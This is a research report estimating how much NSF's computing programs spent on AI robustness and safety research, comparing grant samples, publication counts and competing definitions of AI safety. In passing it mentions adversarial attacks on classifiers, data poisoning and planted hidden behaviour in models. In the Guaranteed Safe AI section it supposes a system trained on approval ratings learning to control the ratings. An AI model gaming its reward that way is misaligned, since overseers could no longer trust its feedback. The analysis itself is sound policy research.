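Search terms can change a count substantially. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) found 1,075 NSF awards, worth $494 million in total, that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" and were active at some point between 1998 and 2017. Searching for "robotics" produced 3,074 awards worth $1.4 billion, and only 146 awards appeared in both sets. Schoeberl and Dohmen's much larger figure for a much shorter period partly reflects the field's growth, but they also used an automatic classifier instead of searching for a phrase.

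FAS acknowledged that a full proposal may include objectives missing from the abstract. Researchers also change direction after they win a grant. A reader using this method would have put the TRUST center in "other", even though it later worked on spam filters. A sample of abstracts is therefore likely to miss work on subjects that were too new to appear in the plans.

The robustness category includes defenses against adversarial inputs, reliability on data unlike the training data, and research that identifies how systems might fail, so it combines failures under attack with accidental ones. One of the study's examples is a project on choosing training data so that an image model learns useful patterns instead of coincidental ones. Some people would call that safety research, and others would call it ordinary work on accuracy. Neural network verification, assured control, and research on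 systems that pursue the wrong goal have no categories of their own. The study may have counted a project that teaches a robot what people want as capabilities research.

Sorting errors matter more than they might seem to, because robustness grants are rare. Suppose that only 4% of AI grants are really about robustness. A reader recognizes 80% of them but also puts 3% of all the other grants in the category by mistake. The measured share is

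0.80 × 4% + 0.03 × 96% = 6.1%,

and almost half the grants in the category don't belong there. A stricter reader could make the opposite error and report too low a share. The researchers warned that their results relied heavily on individual judgment, and they published their classification of every grant in the sample so that others could check it.

### From shares to dollars

FAS put NSF's total AI spending at nearly $800 million a year. That figure covers the whole agency, including AI research in physics, engineering and education, but the 6% applies only to CISE, so multiplying the two to get $48 million does not give an estimate of robustness funding.

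CISE spent $344 million on AI in fiscal 2021, out of $701.78 million across NSF. Six percent of CISE's amount, the estimated share for robustness, is $20.6 million. With the simple margin of error, the range is about $11 million to $30 million a year. The same calculation gives $34 million to $52 million for all four trustworthy directions combined. Five years at the 2021 level would total about $100 million for robustness, though CISE's AI spending may have differed in the other years.

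Even this calculation combines two definitions of AI funding. NSF warns that its AI figures may overlap with other topics and programs. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, reports some AI-related robotics and cybersecurity research under other headings. If CISE's figure omits similar projects, the $344 million leaves out some of the SaTC grants that FAS would have counted as robustness. The budget figure also covers one year's spending, while an award record may combine several years of funding. SCSP (2024), a US technology policy group, complained that federal agencies lack standardized, timely reporting on AI research money. CISE's robustness funding was probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, but the available data are too limited for a more exact estimate.

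| Fiscal year | Type of figure | CISE's AI funding | NSF's total AI funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Actual | $344.00 million | $701.78 million |
| 2023 | Request | $369.80 million | $734.41 million |
| 2024 | Current plan | $342.18 million | $635.65 million |
| 2025 | Current plan | – | $965.18 million |
| 2026 | Request | $284.54 million | $655.23 million |
| 2027 | Request | – | $655.23 million |

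The later edition of NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the figures for 2024 and the 2026 request, and NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives the newest totals. CISE spent about the same amount on AI in 2024 as in 2021, so robustness funding was still about $20 million if its share was still 6%. That share may well have changed, since language models changed what AI researchers worked on after 2022.

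NSF's AI total rose by 52% between the 2024 and 2025 plans. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition, because the 2025 plan counts "autonomy, and related foci" as AI. NSF's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation* also reports that more than $200 million went to about 400 AI startups in 2025. If that money is part of the $965 million, about a fifth of the total went to companies. Applying a share measured on CISE's research grants to the $965 million would make even less sense than applying it to the earlier $800 million.

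NSF had not settled its AI figure for fiscal 2026 when it published the 2027 request in April 2026. The figure may be well above the $655 million requested, because Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for the year after the administration asked for $3.9 billion. The 2027 request would again cut the agency by more than half. NSF estimates that under that budget it would make 2,900 competitive awards, down from 7,400 in the 2025 plan, and fund 8% of proposals.

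### The size of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF planned a $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, with $10 million and about nine awards in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy was to provide $5 million and NSF the other $15 million. According to NSF, the first round awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than planned. The average project received just under $1 million, about twice the maximum for a small SaTC project before 2021.

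The new program spent $10 million a year, about half of what CISE is estimated to have spent annually on robustness before it. Given the sampling error in that estimate, the fraction could be anywhere from a third to almost one. CISE was therefore probably spending more on robustness through its ordinary programs than NSF and its partners later spent through the dedicated program.

The two amounts cover different work, however, because FAS counted defense against attackers as robustness and the dedicated program excluded it. If half of the earlier robustness money went to such defense, about $10 million a year remains, the size of the new program. But FAS may have classified some safe control projects as capabilities or applications, and adding those would raise the earlier figure.

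The new program also continued older lines of research. At least six of the 11 projects in the first round involved robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. A team at Illinois and South Carolina planned "Data-enabled Simplex", named after the backup-controller design that CPS researchers had studied. Princeton researchers planned to monitor robots and intervene when necessary. Only two projects were mainly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one at UCLA and Illinois. Pavithra Prabhakar, one of the program directors NSF named as contacts for the call, had received NSF funding to verify neural network controllers.

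FAS estimated that NSF programs dedicated to trustworthy AI, including one on fairness, came to around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the agency's AI spending. CISE's trustworthy AI grants alone came to an estimated $34 million to $52 million a year, so a substantial share of that money must have come from broader programs. The researchers nevertheless recommended more dedicated programs, arguing that companies may have too little incentive to do this research. They also suggested that NSF could ask every applicant for AI funding to explain how the project would contribute to trustworthy AI.

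### Counting by program

The FAS estimate covers CISE as a whole and does not separate SaTC, CPS and FMitF. Looking up the program behind each sampled grant would not give a reliable split, because the sample has too few robustness grants. If 18 of 300 AI grants were about robustness and five of those came from SaTC, SaTC's estimated share would be 28%, but the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 53%.

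Every NSF award record includes a code for the program that paid for it, so a researcher could get a better count by downloading all the awards from the three programs, without using keywords. This would catch control and verification projects that never use the words "machine learning". The download should include the Directorate for Engineering's part of CPS, and CAREER grants should be counted under the program that handled them.

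The researcher should then combine a collaboration's separate university awards into one project, do the same for grants that moved with a professor, and use proposal dates to decide which projects predate the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call.

Reading every large award and sampling only the smaller ones would remove most of the error caused by differences in award size. If 5% of a random sample of 400 from SaTC's first 3,800 awards were about robust machine learning, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, putting the total between about 110 and 270 awards. FMitF is small enough to read in full.

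At least two people should sort the abstracts separately and report how often they disagree. They should use separate labels for attacks, accidents, wrong goals, verification and control, and give a project more than one label where needed. Readers with a narrow definition of AI safety could then leave out the work on attacks without sorting the grants again.

### Automatic counts

Automatic methods can already process far more grants than FAS read. Schoeberl and Dohmen used the research database Dimensions, whose software classifies grants by field. They found that AI made up 13% of NSF's grants and that the number of AI grants across the US government stayed roughly level from 2017 to 2022. They checked a random sample of 200 grants by hand and judged the data reliable enough for their purpose. But they treated AI as a single field, and wrote that the topics each agency funded within it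 still needed study.

NSF officials said the agency had funded about 500 new AI projects in fiscal 2023, as part of more than $800 million in AI activities, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. Schoeberl and Dohmen's average was almost three times as many grants a year, perhaps partly because NSF counted each collaboration only once.

Two newer studies analyzed NSF award data, but neither measured how much of the money went to safety research. *NSF-SciFy* (2025) extracted scientific claims from the awards database. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) analyzed awards that began between 2023 and 2025 and compared the results by directorate. The FAS sample, which ends in fiscal 2022, is therefore still the most direct estimate.

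A language model could now sort every SaTC, CPS and FMitF abstract at little cost. This would eliminate sampling error, but even a low rate of false positives would inflate the count for a category as rare as robustness. People would need to check a few hundred abstracts by hand, including some the model had rejected, to estimate its error rate and correct the total.

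## Counts of published research

Counts of papers can include work that researchers took up after they won a grant, which a sample of grant abstracts misses. They also show the size of the whole field, regardless of who funded it. But for roughly the same years before NSF's dedicated safety call, researchers' counts of AI safety papers range from 114 to about 30,000.

### Two estimates from Georgetown

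The largest estimates come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO used a "very broad definition" and warned that its software sometimes includes articles that don't belong. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022. The clusters of safety research it highlighted included data poisoning, but also algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

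There were too many abstracts to read, so ETO's staff wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, for guessing whether an article is about safety. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, they kept the rules with at least 74% precision, so at most about a quarter of the articles a rule picked out were mislabeled. They used these rules to label a large set of articles, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in their database. A classifier trained this way can avoid some of the rules' mistakes but can also repeat them.

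The figures in the two editions are hard to reconcile. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30% of the articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The newest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024 and include 11,829 American articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. The American count fell, although replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised it, since American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's data or methods probably changed between editions, so its totals are best read as orders of magnitude.

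In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers by their citations. They found 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained safety keywords, such as "adversarial example" or "inverse reinforcement learning". They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and kept the eight in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Working with clusters let them include relevant papers that didn't contain the keywords.

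The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, about 0.8% of the 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters. Three of them, with 6,154 papers in total, were mainly about robustness. The largest of these had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, while a cluster on testing and verifying machine learning systems had only 781. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017. Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

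Another 4,039 papers were in clusters on reward learning, where a system learns its goal from people, as in the Berkeley work on comparing drives. Toner and Acharya found reward learning an awkward fit with safety because much of the research aimed to make robots more responsive to their users. Their judgments about relevance were also uncertain. They give the share of relevant papers in one reward learning cluster as 81% in one table and 56% in another.

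### Papers at three machine learning conferences

A 2026 study, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and risks from frontier systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields. The researchers published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check the results.

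The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, the study lists 657 papers on interpretability, 298 on adversarial robustness, and nine on "control", which in this field usually means preventing harm from an AI model that may be working against its users, not steering a vehicle safely.

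Most of these papers are too recent to be much evidence of NSF's earlier record. The study includes 9 safety papers from 2019, 26 from 2020, 31 from 2021 and 48 from 2022, for a total of 114 in four years, or 0.7% of the papers accepted. The other 95% of its safety papers date from 2023 or later.

The figure of 114 is also far too low to be a count of robustness research. Toner and Acharya's cluster on adversarial examples had 4,406 papers by 2021, and these three conferences were among the main venues for such work. The language model probably put most of those papers in the reliability class because their abstracts discussed misclassified images rather than misaligned AI.

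The researchers searched the full text of about 2,300 of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and a language model checked each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to a name on the list. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

The published results do not mention NSF, probably because it was not on the list. About a third of American computer science papers acknowledge federal funding, so a search for NSF would likely have found enough papers to rank it near Open Philanthropy. Either way, the 1,700 papers without a link are not evidence of NSF funding, because the search either did not look for NSF or found no credit to it in them. These papers may have had funding from NSF, foreign governments or companies, or no outside funding.

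### Why the totals differ

| Source | Papers searched | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Toner and Acharya | AI research clusters | Up to 2021 | 15,197 | 0.8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| The same, before 2023 | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2022 | 114 | 0.7% |

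ETO could count a paper on gender bias in a hiring model as safety research, but the conference study would class it as ethics, and it would fall outside the three areas that Toner and Acharya chose. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is narrower still. It covers only generative AI, so it excludes research on image classifiers and learned controllers, the main subjects of NSF's earlier awards. For January 2020 to March 2025, it attributes 438 papers on safety and reliability to universities and 255 to AI companies, after dividing the credit for joint papers.

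The choice of venues affects the count just as much. DeepXplore appeared at an operating systems conference, feature squeezing at a network security conference, the altered stop signs at a computer vision conference and Reluplex at a verification conference. A control engineering journal published both the 2016 barrier function paper and the quadrotor experiments. The papers on adversarial training and obfuscated gradients appeared at ICLR and ICML, but in 2018, a year before the conference study's coverage begins. The study therefore includes none of these eight papers. Researchers with SaTC, CPS and FMitF grants often publish at security, control and verification conferences, so a count limited to machine learning conferences leaves out much of the work these programs supported.

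The Georgetown databases cover such venues but can still miss control research. ETO ran its safety classifier only on articles it had already identified as AI. Toner and Acharya required clusters to be at least half AI, and their keywords did not include "verification", "reachability" or "barrier function". A cluster on barrier functions would consist mostly of control theory and would probably have failed both tests. All these counts therefore probably underrepresent assured control.

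### Linking papers to awards

To identify the research these programs funded, a researcher could look up every SaTC, CPS and FMitF award in NSF's Public Access Repository, collect the papers listed under each, remove duplicates and sort the rest by subject. The repository holds papers from NSF grants, and anyone can search it by award number. The results would include papers from any peer-reviewed venue.

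The repository is less useful for the oldest awards. According to NSF's *FAQ*, grantees must deposit their papers only if their proposal arrived or was due on or after January 25, 2016. Every FMitF award and the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning meet that condition. FORCES and VeHICaL are too old, and the Virginia project on hardening classifiers probably is too, by a few months. The rule also covers only journal articles and reviewed conference papers, so a result that stayed a preprint may not appear.

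For older awards, the researcher could use Scopus or Web of Science, commercial databases that extract funders' names from papers. The researcher could also start from the papers. ETO's *Documentation* describes free labels for OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, that mark works likely to concern AI safety or cybersecurity. The researcher could then search the marked papers' acknowledgments for NSF award numbers.

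### Missing and shared credits

Funding data are often missing. In the National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026), the share of American publications with a recorded funder rises from 27.1% in 2002 to 70.5% in 2022. A blank entry may mean that the research had no outside funding, that the authors forgot to acknowledge their funding, or that the software missed the acknowledgment. The gaps are particularly large in computer science. The National Science Board's *Using Funding Acknowledgments to Track Federally Funded Research Over Time* (2023) covers 235,765 American papers in the field from 2018 to 2022. Of these, 33.6% acknowledged federal money and 12.5% another source, which leaves at least 54% with no recorded funder.

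Some of those papers were funded anyway. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues, 2016) reviewed earlier studies that began with papers known to have been supported by a particular funder. In those studies, researchers with grants from Australia's medical research council acknowledged it in 75% of their papers, and only 53% of papers from Dutch climate programs reported any funding. *An Analysis of Acknowledgments in NLP Conference Proceedings* (Wu, 2022) found that some language-processing papers had no acknowledgments. Newer papers may report funding more completely, since NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires accepted papers to disclose every source.

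Databases also misrecord some of the acknowledgments that do exist. Grassano and colleagues read 7,510 British cancer papers by hand and compared the results with two databases. Web of Science identified about 93% of the papers that credited a funder, but listed the funders incorrectly in about 32% of cases. PubMed, a medical database, listed them incorrectly in about 75%. The error rate in computer science could be quite different, but a researcher matching awards should check a sample by hand.

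Some papers credit several funders, so a researcher has to decide how to count them. *NSF-SciFy*, for example, credits NSF, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences and two US government research agencies. Suppose 100 papers credit NSF, of which 40 credit only NSF and 60 also credit two other funders each. NSF's total is 100 if every paper counts in full, and 60 if credit is divided equally among the funders. Neither number measures NSF's share of the cost, since NSF might have paid for a student's entire salary or a single conference trip. That share can't be calculated from the repository's records, which show the award number and the sponsor but no amount.

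Researchers may also credit grants too generously. The National Science Board notes that future funding depends partly on how many publications came out of past grants. That gives a professor a reason to list a grant on a paper it barely supported.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have matched NSF awards to papers on AI safety or robustness. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) comes closest, using Scopus to examine the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences. At the machine learning conferences, 36% of papers named a public or nonprofit funder, about 10% named a company and 53% named no funder. Gnewuch and Ruas studied the influence of large companies, so they did not separate NSF from other public funders or safety from other topics. Their data also left out NeurIPS and all the main security, control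 and verification conferences.

The three most common funders in their wider citation data were the European Union's Horizon 2020 program, a British research council and the German Research Foundation. NSF's absence is surprising because it supported 918,900 publications between 2002 and 2023, according to *U.S. federal agencies cited in the funding acknowledgment section of S&E articles* (2026) from NCSES, NSF's own statistics center. Authors write NSF's name in many ways, and some name only a directorate or a program, so the database may have split NSF's total among several entries. Counting by award number would avoid that problem.

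*A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field, gives grants and counts of papers by topic but does not link individual papers to awards. It lists only $20 million from NSF, the planned size of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, and concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. It seems to omit NSF's standing programs. CISE's estimated spending on robustness from 2018 to 2022 was about $100 million. Including that amount would place NSF second among the listed government funders, behind the UK AI Security Institute ($159 million) and ahead of Britain's ARIA research agency ($74 million). If robustness counts as safety, substantial government funding would also have begun years earlier.

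A matching study might find about 800 federally funded papers. This rough estimate assumes that 40% of the 6,154 papers in Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters had American authors, as in ETO's 2017–2022 data, and that 33.6% of those credited federal money. The real number could be considerably higher, because many computer science papers have no recorded funder. NSF's share would be smaller, because the Defense Department also funded much of this research.

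## Whether the work counts as AI safety and what NSF's money added

Whether work on robust classifiers and verified controllers counts as AI safety depends on how the term is defined, so counting grants or papers can't settle it. Some researchers decide by the harm a system could do when it fails. Others reserve the term for alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to pursue the goals people want. Even if all the work counts, NSF's share of the credit is disputed, because other funders paid for much of the work and some of it might have happened without NSF.

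### Agendas that include robustness

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. Monitoring covers detecting unusual inputs and finding hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model.

They based their case for robustness on rare events as much as on attackers. A car has to stop for a tilted or half-hidden stop sign but ignore one on a shirt or one held upside down by a traffic officer. They suggested that models built to withstand an attacker's worst case might also cope better with rare accidents. By this standard, nearly all the NSF-funded work on attacks counts as AI safety, and so do the verified networks and safe controllers. But the agenda is not an independent endorsement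 of robustness research, since some of its authors worked in that area. Nicholas Carlini, for example, had helped test the nine defenses of 2018.

Gavin Leech made a broader claim in 2020 in a post on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement had paid for much of the early alignment research. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech estimated how much academics contribute without aiming at alignment. The model multiplies the number of academics in AI, about 84,000 to 103,000, by

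relevant share = (C × a + S) × b.

C is the share of AI research that improves capabilities, a is the fraction of that research that also helps with the safety of current systems, and S is the share of AI research that is directly about the safety of current systems. The last factor, b, is the fraction of all this safety work that would also help control far more advanced AI. Leech then discounted the result by 80%, because people who are not trying to solve a problem are less likely to solve it.

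If C is 80%, a is 5%, S is 2% and b is 10%, the relevant share is 0.6%, or 540 of 90,000 academics. The discount reduces that to the equivalent of 108 dedicated researchers. This is about the size of the dedicated field, since one roundup of its work in 2019 included some 110 people. But if b is 1%, the equivalent falls to 11 researchers. Leech acknowledged that the relevance would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems.

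Critics replied in the comments that alignment needs people who concentrate on it. One of them, Buck, guessed that dedicated groups did about 70% of the work by value, which leaves everyone else with 30%, or three-sevenths as much. His estimate was therefore not very far from Leech's. A second commenter objected to the whole method, pointing out that nobody thinks animal welfare gets enough attention just because many academics study animals.

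### Unrealistic attackers and wrong goals

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system that an attacker could fool only with a change nobody would notice, and found none. Yet well over fifty papers on defenses had assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may alter it only slightly. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. To get an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter, the streamer can crop the picture heavily, because viewers will put up with it.

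Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand small changes. They altered only the background of each image, but by as much as they liked, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. When they instead drew random lines across the images, they needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

Their other complaint was that many defenses cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues' model for small color photographs scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack, while an ordinary network scored 95.2% on unaltered images. Suppose the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, and attackers supply a share p of all images. The defended network makes fewer mistakes overall only if

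0.458p + 0.873(1 − p) > 0.952(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 14.7%. Attackers have surely not altered 15% of road signs, though spammers may well send more than 15% of email. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 1.7%.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He argued that an attacker can find a predictable error and exploit it repeatedly, so it matters little how rare the error is in ordinary data. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might help with security later. He and two colleagues had originally proposed the small-change problem as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to other problems, but so far it had not.

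The criticism applies to only part of NSF's record. Gilmer and colleagues exempted some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion, and based their classification of attackers partly on one by Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley. Hendrycks and colleagues later accepted the main point and urged researchers to study visible attacks and attacks the defender has not seen before.

The wrong-goal objection would stand even if every threat model were realistic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is hard to write down a goal that says exactly what people intend. A system trained on people's approval ratings might learn to control the ratings instead of earning them. Robustness does not fix this problem, and could make the system do the wrong thing more reliably.

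Although robustness can't supply the right goal, it can make a roughly right one harder to exploit, at least when the goal is itself a learned model. Both papers connect their problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once someone optimizes for it. Suppose developers train one model to predict what people approve of, then train a second model to score well on that prediction. Training the second model amounts to searching for high-scoring outputs, some of which the first model will overrate. The first model therefore needs to be robust for the same reason a spam filter does.

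### A malware filter, an aircraft and a robot

Hendrycks and colleagues would count a malware classifier hardened against evasion as AI safety both because it resists attackers and because it protects other computers. Gilmer and colleagues would first ask how it was tested. They criticized two defenses for limiting the attacker to a few changes in the features the classifier reads, when real malware authors can rewrite anything as long as the program still works. Someone concerned only with alignment would leave the classifier out, because the danger comes from criminals, not the AI's goals. NSF's first dedicated safety call would also have excluded it.

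The case for counting a verified collision-avoidance network as AI safety is stronger. A wrong output could kill people even without an attacker, and the network's designers can define a wrong output fairly precisely. The main objection is that the proof addresses only part of the risk. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson described a tool that engineers used to check the software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool ruled out certain faults in the code, but it could not rule out a defective transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. Removing all of that software risk would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. The collision-avoidance network is also an easy case for an alignment researcher because its goal is simple to state.

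The research on a robot that learns a passenger's preferences is the closest of the three to alignment, but also the hardest to connect to a particular NSF award. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the approach promising but unreliable, because even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data cannot identify a person's preferences uniquely. If every drive with hard braking also follows the car ahead closely, no number of comparisons will show which of the two the passenger dislikes. The method also depends heavily on assumptions about how people choose. These weaknesses are serious, but the research is still relevant to alignment because it attempts to solve that problem.

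### What carried over to language models

The clearest inheritance from this work is the practice of testing a defense with an attack designed specifically to beat it. Carlini helped run such tests on image defenses in 2018, with NSF support, and on language model defenses in 2025.

Some of the researchers also moved to AI companies. Aleksander Mądry, who co-wrote the adversarial training paper, went to OpenAI in 2023 to lead its team on catastrophic risks. Anca Dragan, who had worked on the robot that learns preferences, began leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. Their careers show that companies valued this background, though both had other qualifications.

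NSF has continued to fund this line of research. The project under award 2442716 includes attacks on language models, and NSF's abstract also covers AI agents made of several parts. The researchers plan to find the weakest part of such an agent and to enforce rules about which sources it should trust and when. This is closer to older work on security and control than to research on slightly altered images.

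On current evidence, NSF deserves little credit for the use of human comparisons to train chatbots. The Berkeley work appeared in the same year as the method that AI companies adopted, so the two look like parallel efforts.

Limits on pixel changes and proofs about whole networks have not carried over to current language models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds added that proofs are irrelevant to the real model if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Reluplex had the same rounding problem.

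### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a three-part approach to getting guarantees for advanced AI without relying on tests alone. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

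"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes assured control on a much larger scale. Its 17 authors include Sanjit Seshia, who led the VeHICaL project, and Clark Barrett, who worked on the Reluplex and Marabou verifiers. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests describing the surroundings in a language like Scenic, monitoring the car while it drives, and keeping a backup controller ready. It also proposes guarantees for household robots, medical diagnosis and efforts to stabilize the climate.

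The dispute is mostly about the world model. Let m be the probability that it leaves out something important, and let q be the verifier's limit on the probability of harm if it doesn't. Then

probability of harm ≤ q + m.

If q is 0.1% and m is 5%, the limit is 5.1%, and even a perfect proof would lower it only to 5%. This is Hatfield-Dodds's objection that the proposal has "just moved [the problem] around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

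One of the proposal's authors replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct more often than one that predicts the temperature itself. This reduces m, although a more cautious model also rules out some safe actions. The author also suggested watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a backup in time. If that works nine times out of ten, the limit in the example falls from 5.1% to 0.6%. For the switching, the author pointed to the black-box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues.

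These replies are convincing for a drone or a power grid, where engineers know roughly what can go wrong, but much weaker for a chatbot. Dickson used the example of proving that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation. A user could post the answer online, put it in a speech or email it to anyone, so nobody knows which people the world model would have to include. A true answer can also mislead when someone takes it out of context.

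The two sides also argued about machines that make DNA. Dickson objected that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggested a narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That looks far more achievable, though it would not stop someone from making a new pathogen.

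Britain's ARIA research agency built a program, Safeguarded AI, around the proposal, with Dalrymple as its first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the program had dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI for the purpose, because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the abilities it needed. In the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reported that £18 million had moved to tools for mathematical modeling and proof, and that an international agreement to run powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

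The program's first application is now cybersecurity, where AI can help people write software that comes with a proof. Barrier functions are still among the kinds of proof it is meant to support. Some researchers still pursue the original idea. For example, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyze. But so far the methods of FMitF and CPS look more useful for checking software and machines that AI helps to build than for proving that a language model is safe. Hatfield-Dodds supports such uses but doesn't consider them a substitute for making AI itself safe.

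### Other funders of the same research

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, entered both areas after NSF. It announced its Assured Autonomy program on August 16, 2017 (DARPA, 2017). The program aimed for continual assurance, meaning evidence of safety that engineers keep updating as a machine learns. In a briefing for applicants, DARPA said that engineers could already assure the safety of electronic brakes that a driver operates, but not of brakes that a trained network applies to avoid a collision. CPS-funded researchers were working on the same problem.

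The second program was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) explained why it created GARD using the example of a stop sign that a classifier mistakes for a 45 mph speed limit sign. This matches the result of Eykholt and colleagues, so NSF-funded work probably helped make the case for a later program at another agency.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, anticipated several awards in one technical area and a single award in another. Intel and Georgia Tech led one GARD team, in what Intel described as a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort. On its program page, *GARD*, DARPA repeated the complaint that robustness tests often use simple measures with little relevance to security. It therefore paid for Armory, a platform that tests defenses in realistic scenarios. It also supported a toolbox that covers poisoning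 and model theft as well as altered inputs (DARPA, 2021). By March 2024, DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). NSF's small grants were better suited to finding a new attack than to building and maintaining shared tools like these.

The National Security Agency was another sponsor. Bauer's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* describes a Carnegie Mellon project on fooling face recognition without arousing a human observer's suspicion, and on hardening classifiers against such attacks. The topic would have fit SaTC equally well.

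Philanthropists paid for a different mix of work. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start a Berkeley center on AI that serves human preferences. Leech quoted a 2018 estimate by Seb Farquhar that put spending across the whole field dedicated to AI safety at $9.09 million. CISE's estimated spending on robustness, about $20 million a year, was more than twice that. Farquhar deliberately excluded people who worked on verification and control for reasons other than AI safety, so his total would have left out most researchers in NSF's three programs.

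### Three ways to divide the credit

The method of assigning credit matters a lot for DeepXplore, the tool that finds errors by comparing networks, because Pei and colleagues acknowledged three NSF awards, three Navy grants and a Google fellowship.

| Method | NSF's credit for the paper |
|---|---|
| Full credit to every funder | 1 |
| Equal shares among funders | 1/3 |
| Equal shares among grants | 3/7 |
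| Counterfactual, if the other funders would have covered the work | 0 |
| Counterfactual, if the work needed NSF's money | 1 |

Full credit counts the same paper once for every funder, and dividing the credit equally among funders is only a convention. Only counterfactual credit measures what NSF's money added, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without NSF.

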